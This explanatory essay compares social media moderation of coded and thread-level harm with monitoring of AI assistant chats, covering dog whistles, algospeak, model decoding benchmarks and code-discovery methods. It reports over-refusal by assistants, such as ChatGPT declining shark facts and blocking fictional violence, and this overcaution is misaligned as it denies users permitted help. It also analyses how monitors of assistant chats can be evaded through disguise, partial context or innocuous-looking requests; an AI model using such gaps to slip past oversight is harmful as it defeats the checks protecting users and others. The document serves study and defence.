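# What social media moderation of coded and thread-level harm teaches about monitoring AI assistants

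## How platforms moderate, and how a chat with an AI assistant differs

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules and acting on violations. The trust and safety team writes the rules and does this work. TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals*, a curriculum from the field's professional association, also lists transparency reports, investigations and dealings with law enforcement among the team's duties.

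Some violations are plain from one message, such as an open threat or a copy of a known abuse image. Other messages can look harmless but do harm because they use a code, because of what came before them, or because dozens of other accounts sent something similar the same evening. Social media companies have worked on such cases for about two decades, with mixed results. The companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT now face similar cases in private conversations between a person and a language model. How much the older experience can help them depends on how moderation works and how these conversations differ from a social network.

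### From written rule to appeal

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes the usual sequence of steps in moderation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, spent two years in discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble.

Moderation starts from written rules. Companies publish a version for users, and some give their reviewers a longer internal one with more definitions, exceptions and examples. When someone posts text or a picture, software compares it with databases of known violating material and blocks any copy. Posts that pass this check go live, typically within seconds.

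From then on, a harmful post stays up until software or a user flags it as something that may break a rule. Most software flags come from classifiers, which are models that give a text a score, such as the probability that it breaks a rule. Engineers train traditional classifiers on examples that people have already sorted, so that they predict how those people would have sorted a new one. The company then picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts or sends the case to a person. Many services set a very high threshold for automatic removal, which is common for spam, and leave less certain cases to a reviewer.

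A classifier's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Raising the threshold for a flag usually improves precision but lowers recall, because the classifier then passes over doubtful cases, some of which are harmful. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all monitored cases that are harmful. When the base rate is very low, even a good classifier can raise more wrong flags than right ones.

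Users raise the other flags. According to Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques*, user reports come only after people have seen the post, and they are inconsistent because people disagree about what is unacceptable. Malicious users can also file false reports to get someone else's posts removed. Ofcom found that some services trust their classifiers more than their users for certain harms. YouTube reported that automated flagging was first to detect 93.7% of the videos it removed in early 2023. On Microsoft's Xbox services in late 2022, the comparable figure was 100% for phishing and 27.9% for adult sexual content. These percentages count only content the companies acted on, so they don't show how much harmful material was never flagged.

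Flagged posts wait in a long review queue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day by late 2021. It ranks flagged posts by how likely a violation is, how quickly the post is spreading and how severe the harm could be, so that a dangerous, fast-spreading post doesn't wait behind thousands of trivial ones. A post often stays visible while it waits, perhaps lower in people's feeds.

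A reviewer then keeps the post, removes it, or escalates a difficult case to people with more experience or authority. The platform may also sanction the account after a removal, for example with a temporary posting ban or a suspension, and platforms report some illegal material to the police. The user can normally appeal and add context, after which a moderator upholds the decision or restores the post.

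Ofcom points out that this arrangement limits how many people see violating posts but does not guarantee that nobody does. Reviewers generally see only what a classifier or a user has flagged. If a harmful message looks innocent to most users and the classifier misses it, it may never reach a reviewer with the knowledge or time to understand it.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company was testing tools built on large language models while cutting back on outside moderation firms. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, explained the appeal of language models in *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (Willner, 2024). He said that a traditional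 classifier needs thousands or tens of thousands of newly sorted examples each time the policy changes, while a language model can read the policy itself, so changing its behaviour means editing the text. Within a week or two of getting GPT-4, he and a few engineers had it agreeing with his own decisions more than 90% of the time.

That result shows agreement with one expert, but it does not show how the model would do on messages whose meaning depends on context outside the text. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) is more cautious about this. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, hopes language models will reduce wrongful removals and cover smaller languages better, but it also lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the things they struggle with.

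### What a single message can hide

A small group might call its members gardeners and an attack on a family "weeding". If one of them posts "The gardeners will be on Elm Street this Saturday", outsiders will read it as neighbourhood news. The post is an example of coded language, which is any wording, number, emoji or image that stands for something its writer does not say openly. A reviewer has to know the group's vocabulary to catch it.

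Sometimes a harmful message contains no code. "See you at the bus stop at four" is an arrangement between friends, but it is a threat if the sender has spent three days telling a classmate what will happen when he catches him alone. The harm shows only in the thread, the series of connected messages to which this one belongs. Ravi Iyer, who used to count bullying reports as a data scientist at Meta, gave a harder case on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025). If one pupil writes "nice sweater" to another, he said, it breaks no policy, and nobody can tell whether it is a compliment or a taunt without knowing a lot about the two of them. Some of their history may never have been on the platform.

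A third kind of harm is coordinated harassment, in which several accounts act together against one target. It can occur without coded language or a message history. For example, forty accounts might each write to the same woman in one night to ask, "Did you sleep well?" A reviewer who opens any one of these messages would find nothing to remove, because the harassment is only apparent when messages are compared across accounts.

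Platforms learned to handle some of this by tracking how accounts behaved rather than what they wrote. A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team recalls in *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay from the evaluation company Forum AI, that people misspelled slurs, put text inside images and used codes that changed weekly, so classifiers that judged only content were always behind. A misinformation classifier might instead give little weight to what a post said and rely mainly on how fast, and in what pattern, accounts were resharing it. The former staff member judges such signals "far more reliable". Most of these signals have no counterpart in a chat with an assistant.

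### What changes in a chat with an assistant

The process Ofcom describes relies on content having an audience. Ofcom finds that limiting views matters less on dating sites and messaging apps, where a message goes to one person or a few. Those services depend more on identity checks at sign-up, filters that recipients control, and recipients reporting senders. In a chat with an assistant, the user's messages usually have no recipient other than the assistant. If a man asks for help frightening his former partner, she cannot report the conversation because she does not know it exists. A user harmed by the conversation itself could report it, but may not recognise the harm or may not want the chat to stop. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* found far less mention of moderation by users in the policies of generative AI tools than in those of traditional online communities.

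A chat with an AI assistant has no audience, so the provider also has no resharing to measure. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can compare behaviour across accounts, which might still let them catch people who work together. Within any one conversation, though, the provider has little evidence besides the text.

The second difference, which favours the provider, is that the company's own model writes half of an assistant chat. A platform moderator acts after users have posted, and can leave the post up, make it less visible, remove it or sanction the account. An assistant can decline, answer the harmless part of a request, ask what the user needs the information for, or suggest where to get help. The provider can shape that reply by checking the user's message, training the model to respond well, or checking what the model writes, which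 most teams do while the text is already appearing on the user's screen. The former Meta staff member would put most of the effort into training, and would use the check on incoming messages mainly to work out what the person is asking and in what circumstances.

Changing the reply does not remove the sorting problem, because someone still has to teach the model which requests call for caution. Moderators would recognise the mistakes that result. Willner recalled that when ChatGPT first launched, it would not give people facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it to avoid violence. The University of Chicago team reviewed more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in generative AI tools. Users generally said that the tools blocked obviously malicious material well, but writers of historical and fantasy fiction complained that the tools blocked violence in their stories. People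 who post about filters are not a random sample, so the posts show what kind of mistake happens but not how often.

Because the company writes half of the conversation, it may also be legally liable for that half. American law generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, but legal experts largely expect no such shield for the output of language models (Carozza and Nossel, 2025, *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*).

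The provider of an AI assistant can read both sides of a chat from the first message. In the sweater case, much of what a reviewer lacks is a shared past outside the platform. A user and an assistant have hardly any past outside the log, so the log is closer to complete, although the provider still can't see the user's intentions and circumstances. Outsiders have less access than they do on social media. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, writes that researchers can study a social media algorithm from outside, at least for public profiles, by collecting what it shows people. Only the user and the company can see a chat, so outside auditors may have to ask users to donate their conversations. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team and saw how easily companies withdrew data access they had granted voluntarily.

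Belli also describes how much more people reveal to chatbots. Social media companies infer what someone likes or fears from clicks, while chatbot users state it outright, including medical details and secrets they have told nobody else. Users who want useful help have a reason to be explicit, since a model can only help with what it can understand, so monitors may have less to decode than on a platform where people signal to an in-group. But this openness also makes every unnecessary review more invasive. A reviewer who follows up a wrong flag on a public post reads something its author had already published, whereas a reviewer of an assistant chat may read a private confession.

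### Whether the experience transfers

Many people from the trust and safety field think AI companies should draw on it much more than they do. Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, gives speed as the main reason in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025). She recalls that social media companies took years to set up a shared database of terrorist content, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) argues that attention has gone to models, although people use products, and that consumer services already use tested methods to assess product risks. David Sullivan, who heads the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry body, made the same point to Frazier and colleagues. He added that AI companies keep their safety researchers, responsible AI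 staff and trust and safety teams too far apart. His organisation's framework of practices is now an international standard, ISO/IEC 25389. Carozza and Nossel, both members of the Oversight Board, want users to be able to object to an answer, get a response and reach a human when the harm is severe. They also found the rules thin, noting that in late 2025 Meta's use policy for its AI ran to just over three pages, compared with roughly 80 for its social networks.

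Some of the doubters have just as much experience. Iyer told Frazier and colleagues that Meta could push its hate speech numbers down fairly far, partly because it had defined what counted, but people went on reporting harm that the definition missed. For instance, people often stir up hatred by publicising a real crime by a member of the hated group, and no extra rule quite covers that. Iyer would rather change the design, with limits on how many strangers a new account can contact, and measure success by asking users what has happened to them. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* goes further and calls the choice between keeping a post up and taking it down the wrong question from the start. Willner thinks the industry is bad at classifying content. When twelve Facebook employees with a year's experience classified child abuse material without conferring, they agreed only about 40 percent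 of the time. According to leaked Meta documents cited by the digital rights group EFF, the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time.

The doubters have stronger quantitative evidence. The case for transfer rests on analogy and professional experience, and none of its advocates measures whether a moderation method works on assistant chats. Some also recommend institutions they belong to. But the doubters criticize how platforms classify content, and most of the advocates' recommendations are for other practices. An appeal process or an outside audit could be worth copying even from a platform with poor classifiers. Gahntz (2023), in *AI’s Content Moderation Moment is Here*, took roughly this position early on. He conceded that moderation "is still awful" but wanted AI companies to copy its transparency reports, for example by publishing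 how often they reject prompts and why. Even on platforms, EFF finds that many of the safeguards researchers and campaigners have asked for are not fully in place.

AI companies have already adopted this sorting from social media moderation. Willner said in 2024 that, apart from training, the existing controls on generative AI were moderation techniques applied to the user's prompt or the model's output, and that training itself relied on people or models sorting examples of good and bad behaviour. If that sorting is unreliable, its errors carry over to the assistant. He expects language models to sort better than tired reviewers making a thousand decisions a day. But he said social media had not prepared anyone for users who argue with the system. People evade a platform's filters, while a user can spend many turns persuading or bullying a model into producing what its makers trained it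 to refuse.

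## How coded language carries a hidden meaning

Much of the evasion platforms face relies on coded language. The classic form is the dog whistle, an expression with an innocent meaning for most people and a second meaning for an in-group. Politicians used dog whistles long before there were automated filters to avoid. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) searched a century of speeches in the US Congress for racial dog whistles and found that they became more common after 1954, when the Supreme Court ordered public schools to integrate and open racism grew less acceptable. The count is rough because it includes literal uses of the same words.

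### Two audiences for one sentence

According to the linguists Henderson and McCready, a speaker who uses a dog whistle conveys both a message, which is the ordinary content of the sentence, and a persona, which is the kind of person the speaker comes across as. Mendelsohn and colleagues illustrate this account with the sentence "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment".

Most listeners pick up only the message. They take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly and hear a complaint about well-travelled people. Antisemitic listeners also recognise the persona, because people in their circles talk about cosmopolitans this way. They put the two together and conclude that the speaker means Jews. If a critic objects, the speaker can insist on the literal reading, which is what most of the audience heard anyway. The critic then has to show what the speaker intended, which the sentence alone can't prove.

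A list of suspicious words is of limited use to a moderator because so much depends on the persona. A travel magazine can call its readers cosmopolitan without any second meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and warn that most of the terms have harmless literal uses, which may be more common than the coded ones. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched Reddit comments and congressional speeches for terms from this glossary. They got about 7 million matches, but the search could not separate coded uses from innocent ones. "Soy", for example, usually refers to a bean, but some people use it to mock liberal men as weak.

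Henderson and McCready distinguish two types of dog whistle. Type I signals only the speaker's persona, while Type II also changes the message. The phrase "wonder-working power" is Type I. It isn't hateful, and a speaker can use it to let other Evangelical Christians know that he shares their faith. "Cosmopolitan" is Type II, because antisemites understand a complaint about cosmopolitans to be about Jews rather than worldly people.

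A Type II dog whistle changes what a post claims, so moderators can apply a rule against hateful content if they can establish the second meaning. With a Type I dog whistle, the sentence itself contains nothing to remove. The phrase is at most evidence about the person who wrote it, and that evidence is weak if outsiders have started using the phrase too.

Some dog whistles influence people who don't notice them. In *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), the philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes these from "overt code", which sends a clear message to people in the know. The usual example of the unnoticed kind is a television advertisement from George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed a rape while on temporary release. According to Mendelsohn and colleagues, the advertisement was powerful among white voters until critics publicly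 called it racist. Horton's name then quickly stopped working as a dog whistle, and the members of Congress who mentioned it were increasingly liberal.

### Substitutes, emoji and algospeak

"Cosmopolitan" draws on an old stereotype, so an outsider who knows some history might guess its second meaning, but an arbitrary substitute offers no such clue. In 2016, white supremacists on the forum 4chan started "Operation Google", agreeing on ordinary words to stand in for slurs. Mendelsohn and colleagues include these terms in their classification of dog whistles, as names linked to the group arbitrarily or by sound. A reader has to learn the substitution from someone or infer it from many uses, and a filter that blocked the words would also block a lot of ordinary talk.

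Some emoji stand for a word that sounds similar, some for a group of people, and some only signal a persona. The glossary includes a row of hearts that refers to the women's suffrage movement and that opponents of transgender rights have adopted to identify themselves. Such codes often appear in screen names and profile descriptions, where a system that reads only posts will miss them. The Oversight Board has also ruled on emoji codes.

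Algospeak is the use of substitute words or symbols to avoid automated moderation, for harmful or harmless reasons. It differs from a dog whistle, which is meant to hide its meaning from some people. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock observe in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) that algospeak users want a broad human audience to understand them and only the machine to miss the meaning. Most people can work out "unalive" the first time they see it. In *@lgosp3@k*, the linguist erynn young describes algospeak on TikTok more as a set of methods than a vocabulary. Users change spellings, borrow foreign words that sound right, mouth a word silently or make up a new one, and when the platform starts detecting one form, they produce another.

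Many of these users have done nothing wrong. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studies TikTok, told the Illinois News Bureau that the platform sometimes deletes or suppresses posts that merely mention suicide, race, gender or sex. The users who most feared this were mainly from marginalised groups. TikTok publishes no figures on how often it happens to different groups, so her evidence comes from what creators say and do. Survivors of abuse and people in distress would have reason to disguise their words, because describing an assault or suicidal thoughts requires the very words that a filter for sexual or suicidal content is likely to look for. A post that uses those words plainly may never reach the people who could support its author.

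Bullies can use the same methods. Young found no harmful algospeak on TikTok but warned that it could hide threats and hate speech. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found harmful uses on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. The filter there usually masks common swear words, so players often insult one another in coded language. A disguised word therefore shows that the writer expected a filter to block the plain version, but it is weak evidence of whether blocking it would have been right.

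### What language models can decode

Older moderation tools did badly on dog whistles. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested Perspective, a widely used Google tool that scores text for toxicity. They took 237 hateful sentence templates and filled the gap for a group's name with a standard name such as "Jewish people", a slur or a dog whistle. Across the 7,665 resulting sentences, those with dog whistles got lower toxicity scores than those with standard names, although the rest of the sentence was just as hateful. Sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than those with standard names, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. The researchers suspect that Perspective didn't recognise some slurs as words for a group of people.

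They also asked GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, what the terms in their glossary secretly meant. It gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its outputs with no help, 43.7% when the prompt defined dog whistles, and 54.3% when the prompt also included the cue word "secretly". GPT-3 did much better on terms from mainstream politics than on terms from the internet. Even the best of these results overstates how well the model would moderate, because the researchers had already picked out the suspicious word, while a monitor reading ordinary messages must find that word itself.

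Kruk and colleagues set a more realistic task in 2024. They gave four models 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle, and asked whether one was present, which word it was and what it meant. After seeing a few examples, the best model, Gemini, correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 86.7% of the time, but it defined the term correctly only 73.5% of the time. Sixty-two crowd workers scored 66.8% and 47.3% on the same sentences. The models therefore beat untrained people, but this result doesn't show how they compare with trained moderators. On a real platform, far fewer than half of posts contain dog whistles, so at the same accuracy most flags would be wrong.

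More recent results depend heavily on how much context the model gets. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied the slang of two extremist forums, the misogynistic Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. Specialists checked definitions written by Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. For Incels, 44.7% of its definitions were correct when it was given only the word and a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% were correct when it was given full instructions and ten posts that used the word. Spotting in-group words was harder. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront, and showing the models example posts generally raised recall but lowered precision. In one translated post, Llama 3.3 took a slang word for suicide to mean forming a romantic relationship. De Kock and colleagues suggest that removing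 toxic text from training data may contribute to such mistakes.

Codes that partly reveal their target are easier for models to recognize. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) found that GPT-4 gave high hate scores to posts with semi-coded insults for Muslims, many of them distortions of the words "Muslim" or "Islam". Without such a hint, a model can miss the hidden meaning completely. In some French online communities, "Swedes" is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. When *ToxiFrench* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a post that called something no more expensive than "teachers and Swedes", the model explained it as a price comparison. A person who didn't know the code would probably have read it the same way.

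Models have improved since then, but no single one is clearly best. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese online reviews, such as the phrase in its title. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false flags, a small Qwen model had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance. GPT-5-mini was also tested but did not lead on any of these measures.

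Models also make the opposite mistake and classify harmless language as hateful. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined how AI moderation systems treat reclaimed slurs, words that members of a targeted group now use among themselves with pride. No system reliably agreed with the community's own judgment, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. A definition helped a great deal in the GPT-3 experiment, but GPT-3 only had to recall what a word could mean, while these systems had to decide what a particular writer meant by it.

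Companies have released stronger models since most of these tests, and a current one may well handle the example about the Swedes. It would still have trouble with a reclaimed slur in a single post by an unknown author. Henderson and McCready's account suggests that this is because the meaning depends on who is speaking, and the text may not show who that is.

### The trade-off between being understood and being detected

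Disguising a message to get past a filter also makes it harder for people to read. Fillies and colleagues tried to measure this trade-off. They began with 20 false statements about COVID-19, all of which GPT-4o had classified as misinformation, and had GPT-4o pick the six words in each that mattered most to its classification. A researcher then used seven methods, including new spellings, emoji, paraphrases and code words, to disguise between one and five of those words, starting with the most important. This produced 700 altered statements.

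Seven models then took two tests. In the detection test they said whether each statement contained misinformation. In the understanding test they tried to restore the original words. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, along with models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen. For each model and type of disguise, Fillies and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

share understood = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

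Here d is the amount of disguise, α sets how steeply understanding falls, and β is the value of d at which understanding drops to half. Detection follows a curve of the same shape with its own values of α and β. A writer who wants to reach readers without having the post removed would look for the d that maximizes the share of readers who understand multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. For instance, if 80% of readers understand a post and it has a 40% chance of escaping detection, the product is 0.32. A heavier disguise that only 40% understand but that has an 80% chance of escaping detection gives the same product.

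Detection fell significantly as disguise increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and understanding fell significantly in 33. The trend was clearest for code words. Six of the models missed half the statements at between 1.7 and 2.7 code words per statement. (For GPT-4o-mini, the paper gives 2.7 in one place and 3.7 in another.) But with only about one code word per statement, the models failed to restore half of the original words. Common misspellings had little effect on detection, presumably because models have seen the usual letter swaps many times.

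The code-word result is limited good news for moderators, since the code words made messages harder to understand before they did much to hide them from detection. Some other disguises hid the harm while leaving the message readable. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, could still restore most of the altered words after they had stopped flagging most of the statements. Reading a disguised message and recognising that it breaks a rule are evidently separate skills, even within one model.

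The study's main weakness is that it had no human subjects. Its "understanding" curves show when language models stop recognizing a word's meaning, but people who share a code could understand it under much heavier disguise. Fillies and colleagues expect this, because in their theory a group with more shared background can tolerate more disguise. They also used only 20 English statements on one topic. A model can check a claim about COVID-19 against facts it learned in training, but "We need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" contains no false claim to check.

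### Does an assistant have to understand the code?

Users who want useful help from an assistant have an incentive to be explicit, which gives AI companies some reason for hope. If the assistant can work out from the conversation what a harmful request means, an equally able monitor reading the same conversation should be able to do so too. A code too obscure for the monitor would therefore also keep the assistant from helping. For example, if one of the gardeners asks how to "weed" a house on Elm Street, an assistant that doesn't know the group's code will give him gardening advice. If he then explains the code, the monitor can read his explanation in the log.

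The argument is somewhat persuasive, and it points to a real difference from social media, where the human audience often knows things that the classifier doesn't. It also suggests that users have little reason to send an assistant Type I dog whistles, since there is no in-group in the chat to impress. Some will still use in-group words out of habit. de Kock and colleagues quote a post from Incels that recommends exercise in heavy forum slang. A user who asked an assistant for a training plan in the same slang would reveal something about the company he keeps, but the slang wouldn't change what he was asking for.

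None of these studies tested the argument on real conversations with assistants, however, and its premises don't always hold. The monitor may be less able than the assistant. A company that checks every message has a financial reason to use a small, cheap model, which may take "Swedes" literally when the larger model in the conversation does not. The monitor may also see less of the conversation. If it reads only the latest message, it misses an explanation that the user gave twenty messages earlier, and the jump from 44.7% to 90.3% in de Kock and colleagues' experiment suggests that this could make a large difference. Even the same model with the same text could fall short, since models in the algospeak study restored words in statements they failed to flag. Having the monitor write out what the user means before it judges the request might help, but *Policy Over Purpose* is a reason not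 to expect too much from better prompts.

A second problem is that many harmful plans include tasks the assistant can do without knowing the plan. Suppose the gardener asks for a cheerful flyer inviting everyone to a gardening day on Elm Street this Saturday. The assistant can write an excellent flyer by taking the request literally, and the members who receive it will understand the other meaning. No monitor could catch this from the conversation alone, because a real gardening club would use the same words.

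The argument fails for a different reason when a user is in distress, because a person who hints at suicide may not be asking for help with it. Someone might ask for a short poem about a long sleep, and the assistant could write it without ever recognizing the hidden meaning, which matters most. A monitor that does notice a euphemism can still misjudge it. Calhoun says that "unalive" has spread from TikTok to other platforms, so a user who types it to an assistant may just be using their usual word. If the monitor treats the euphemism as a sign of bad intent, it will group a person who needs care with people trying to evade the filter.

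Finally, a user can ask the assistant to write coded text for posting somewhere else. The assistant usually understands the hidden meaning in this case, because the user has to say what the text should convey and that a filter shouldn't catch it. An able monitor can understand the request too, but it can't easily tell whether the request is harmful. A man who wants to taunt a classmate without the platform noticing may ask for much the same rewording as a woman whose posts about surviving an assault keep disappearing. If the user pastes in the original message, it often shows whether the request is harmful. If the user asks only for a list of harmless-sounding substitutes, the AI company sees just a question about language, and the platform where the abuse later appears sees just the finished code.

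## Finding new codes before the lists go out of date

Once a moderator knows what a code means, the easiest way to catch it again is with a term list, a file of words, phrases, numbers and emoji that software compares with every new post. The list covers only codes that somebody has already noticed, so its value depends on how quickly people find new ones.

### How people build a term list, and why it decays

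The 2026 study of coded Chinese reviews, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, describes in detail how its researchers found new codes. They started with 23 coded reviews that had circulated on social media or in the news, then read 5,391 restaurant reviews by hand and found only 19 more. From these examples, they listed 100 codes, each made up of characters that carried a hidden meaning. They used software to search about 118,000 reviews for the listed codes, read the matches, and added any new codes to the list for the next search. They stopped when a search turned up nothing new. With some help from an existing dictionary of Chinese sound-alikes, they ended up with 900 coded reviews and 184 different codes.

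A plain search finds only the exact string. Moderators can widen it by listing known variants under each term, or by writing patterns that cover many words at once. Patterns suit some communities very well. On the Incels forum, de Kock and colleagues had an expert confirm 1,401 words as in-group language, and 570 of them contained one of seven recurring parts, such as "maxx", "pill" or "mog". Patterns for those seven parts would therefore catch many words that nobody has listed yet. They would also match "pillow" and "smog", and looser matching usually causes wrongful blocking of this kind.

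Lists work best on codes that are already widely known, and they go out of date because users keep inventing new ones. In the Chinese data, 111 of the 184 codes appeared only once, so adding them to the list caught nothing further. The most common code appeared 102 times, but it was just a cute spelling of a grammatical particle. The researchers argue that funny or memorable codes spread widely and become less effective at hiding meaning as they spread, so users who still want to hide what they mean have to invent more obscure ones.

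### What happened when Instagram restricted eating-disorder tags

The best-known example of this decay comes from Instagram. In 2012 the company restricted hashtags popular in pro-eating-disorder communities, where people exchange advice and support and treat anorexia or bulimia as an acceptable way to live. Some tags, including "thighgap" and "thinspiration", stopped appearing in search results, although people could still post them. Other tags stayed searchable but came with a warning about graphic content and links to help. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how the communities reacted.

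People largely stopped using the banned terms and switched to altered spellings. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), the university's summary of the study, users created an average of 40 variants for each of the 17 restricted terms, including 107 for "thighgap". Posts with the new tags got 15 to 30 percent more likes and comments than posts with the originals. Self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts also came up more often in these posts than in those from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

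Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested that engagement rose because people had more to look at. Before the ban, a search for a tag returned that tag, but afterwards it returned dozens of similar ones. This explanation is plausible, but comparing old and new tags can't show that the ban caused the whole increase. The users who learned a new spelling were probably the most committed ones, who would have liked and commented more anyway, and Instagram was growing fast. The evidence that the ban failed to break up the communities is much stronger than the evidence that it made them worse.

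Instagram could have kept up with the new spellings, but that would have worked only for a while. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that users later avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether, which left term lists with nothing to match. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and putting links to help organisations on the pages the tags lead to.

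Part of this history would not repeat itself with an AI assistant. The Instagram users had to settle on spellings that others could find, but a person chatting with an assistant doesn't need to be found. The algospeak experiment by Fillies and colleagues also showed that language models can read common misspellings with little trouble, so a monitor built on a model should catch the kind of variant that got past Instagram's list. It might still miss a new word that doesn't resemble the old one.

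### Four ways to search for new codes

Researchers have tried to automate the search for such words. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts, many of them aimed at euphemisms or criminal jargon, and tests several methods on dog whistles.

One approach looks for words that are used differently in two communities, such as a suspect forum and a general one. It needs a large collection of posts from each. A program called Word2Vec turns every word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar surroundings get similar numbers. On the general forum, "weeding" would end up close to "pruning" and "mulch". On a forum where it means attacking a family, it might end up close to "address" and "tonight". The method then ranks words by how much these neighbours differ between the two forums. It typically errs by flagging innocent specialist terms, such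 as "discharge" on a forum for nurses. It also needs many examples of a word, and a brand-new code has few.

Masked-word prediction starts from a code that moderators already know. The program takes sentences that contain the code, blanks it out, and uses a language model trained to fill gaps to predict the missing word. Words that the model predicts repeatedly become candidate codes. However, most words that fit a gap are ordinary ones. In "The gardeners will be ___ on Saturday", the model will rank "working" and "closed" far above another code. The basic version also proposes only single items from the model's fixed vocabulary, so it misses phrases and newly invented words.

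Moderators can also find new codes by looking at the accounts and places where known codes turn up and picking out the vocabulary that sets them apart. De Kock and colleagues used a method of this type, which takes account of the social and time patterns in a forum's conversations, to pull 3,050 candidate words from each of two extremist forums. Experts confirmed 46% of the candidates from Incels and 13% of those from Stormfront as in-group language. The researchers deliberately set a low threshold because they wanted wrong candidates for their tests, but the figures give an idea of how much sorting is left for a person. Many of the confirmed words will also be harmless slang, since extremists talk about exercise and films too.

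The newest option is to give a language model a post and a definition of a dog whistle, and ask it to list any it finds. This needs no special training, and the model can return whole phrases. Its most common error is labeling ordinary language as coded. It also tends to name old, well-known codes, which moderators probably already have on their lists.

### How well the searches work

Sasse and colleagues built the FETCH! benchmark to compare such methods. A system gets a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest. The easiest of the three collections has 16,000 Reddit posts, each containing a dog whistle. The next has about 300,000 posts from Gab, a network popular with the far right. The last has 7 million tweets, of which 6 million contain no known dog whistle and 1 million contain a word or phrase that might be one.

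The score combines precision P and recall R, both counted in terms rather than posts:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

This version gives more weight to precision, because a person has to check every suggestion. The researchers also built a system, EarShot, which finds the posts most similar in meaning to posts with known codes. It then either asks a language model to list the dog whistles in those posts, or uses a classifier or language model to remove the harmless-looking ones and extracts keywords from the rest. The table gives each method's best F0.5 score, out of 100.

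| Method | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec neighbours of known codes | 5.91 | 1.86 | 2.47 |
| Masked words | 1.14 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Masked phrases | 2.03 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| EarShot, filter and keywords | 14.55 | 5.70 | 4.63 |
| EarShot, direct question to a model | 23.29 | 3.52 | 1.17 |

These scores are poor. On Twitter, the version of EarShot that directly asked the best of three small language models found 60% of the hidden codes, but made about a hundred wrong suggestions for each right one. The version with the filter was right 10% of the time and found about two codes in all. On Gab, the filter mostly let through open slurs, which don't require a discovery tool, while plain Word2Vec found subtler terms. No method found any of the emoji codes. Sasse and colleagues conclude that EarShot is promising but needs more work before it can cover large platforms thoroughly.

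The benchmark counts a real discovery as an error if the term is missing from the glossary, so the researchers read EarShot's output by hand. On Gab they found people using "Wakanda", the fictional African country from the *Black Panther* film, and "Wakandans" to insult Black Americans, which is the kind of code a moderator would want to find. Another of their finds, "oligarchy", is less convincing, since the post they quote attacks a "deep state" and would read much the same without the word. On Twitter the best system found nothing new.

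In other respects the test is too easy. The terms were hidden only from the program, and a language model's training data may have included explanations of them. Possible dog whistles are also far more common in the Twitter collection than on Twitter itself. The models were small even for 2025, though, so a current one would probably be better at recognising what a suspicious post means. It would still produce long lists of candidates for people to check, because new codes are rare among all the words people use.

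### Extremist forums and Chinese reviews

Models are much more useful once they have a candidate word to judge. De Kock and colleagues' best model was better at spotting in-group words from Incels than from Stormfront, but much of that gap came from the recurring word parts. Excluding the words that contained them lowered its F1 score for Incels by nine points and closed more than half of the gap. Telling the model about the forum, its ideology and what counts as in-group language added roughly ten points on both forums compared with giving it only a bare definition.

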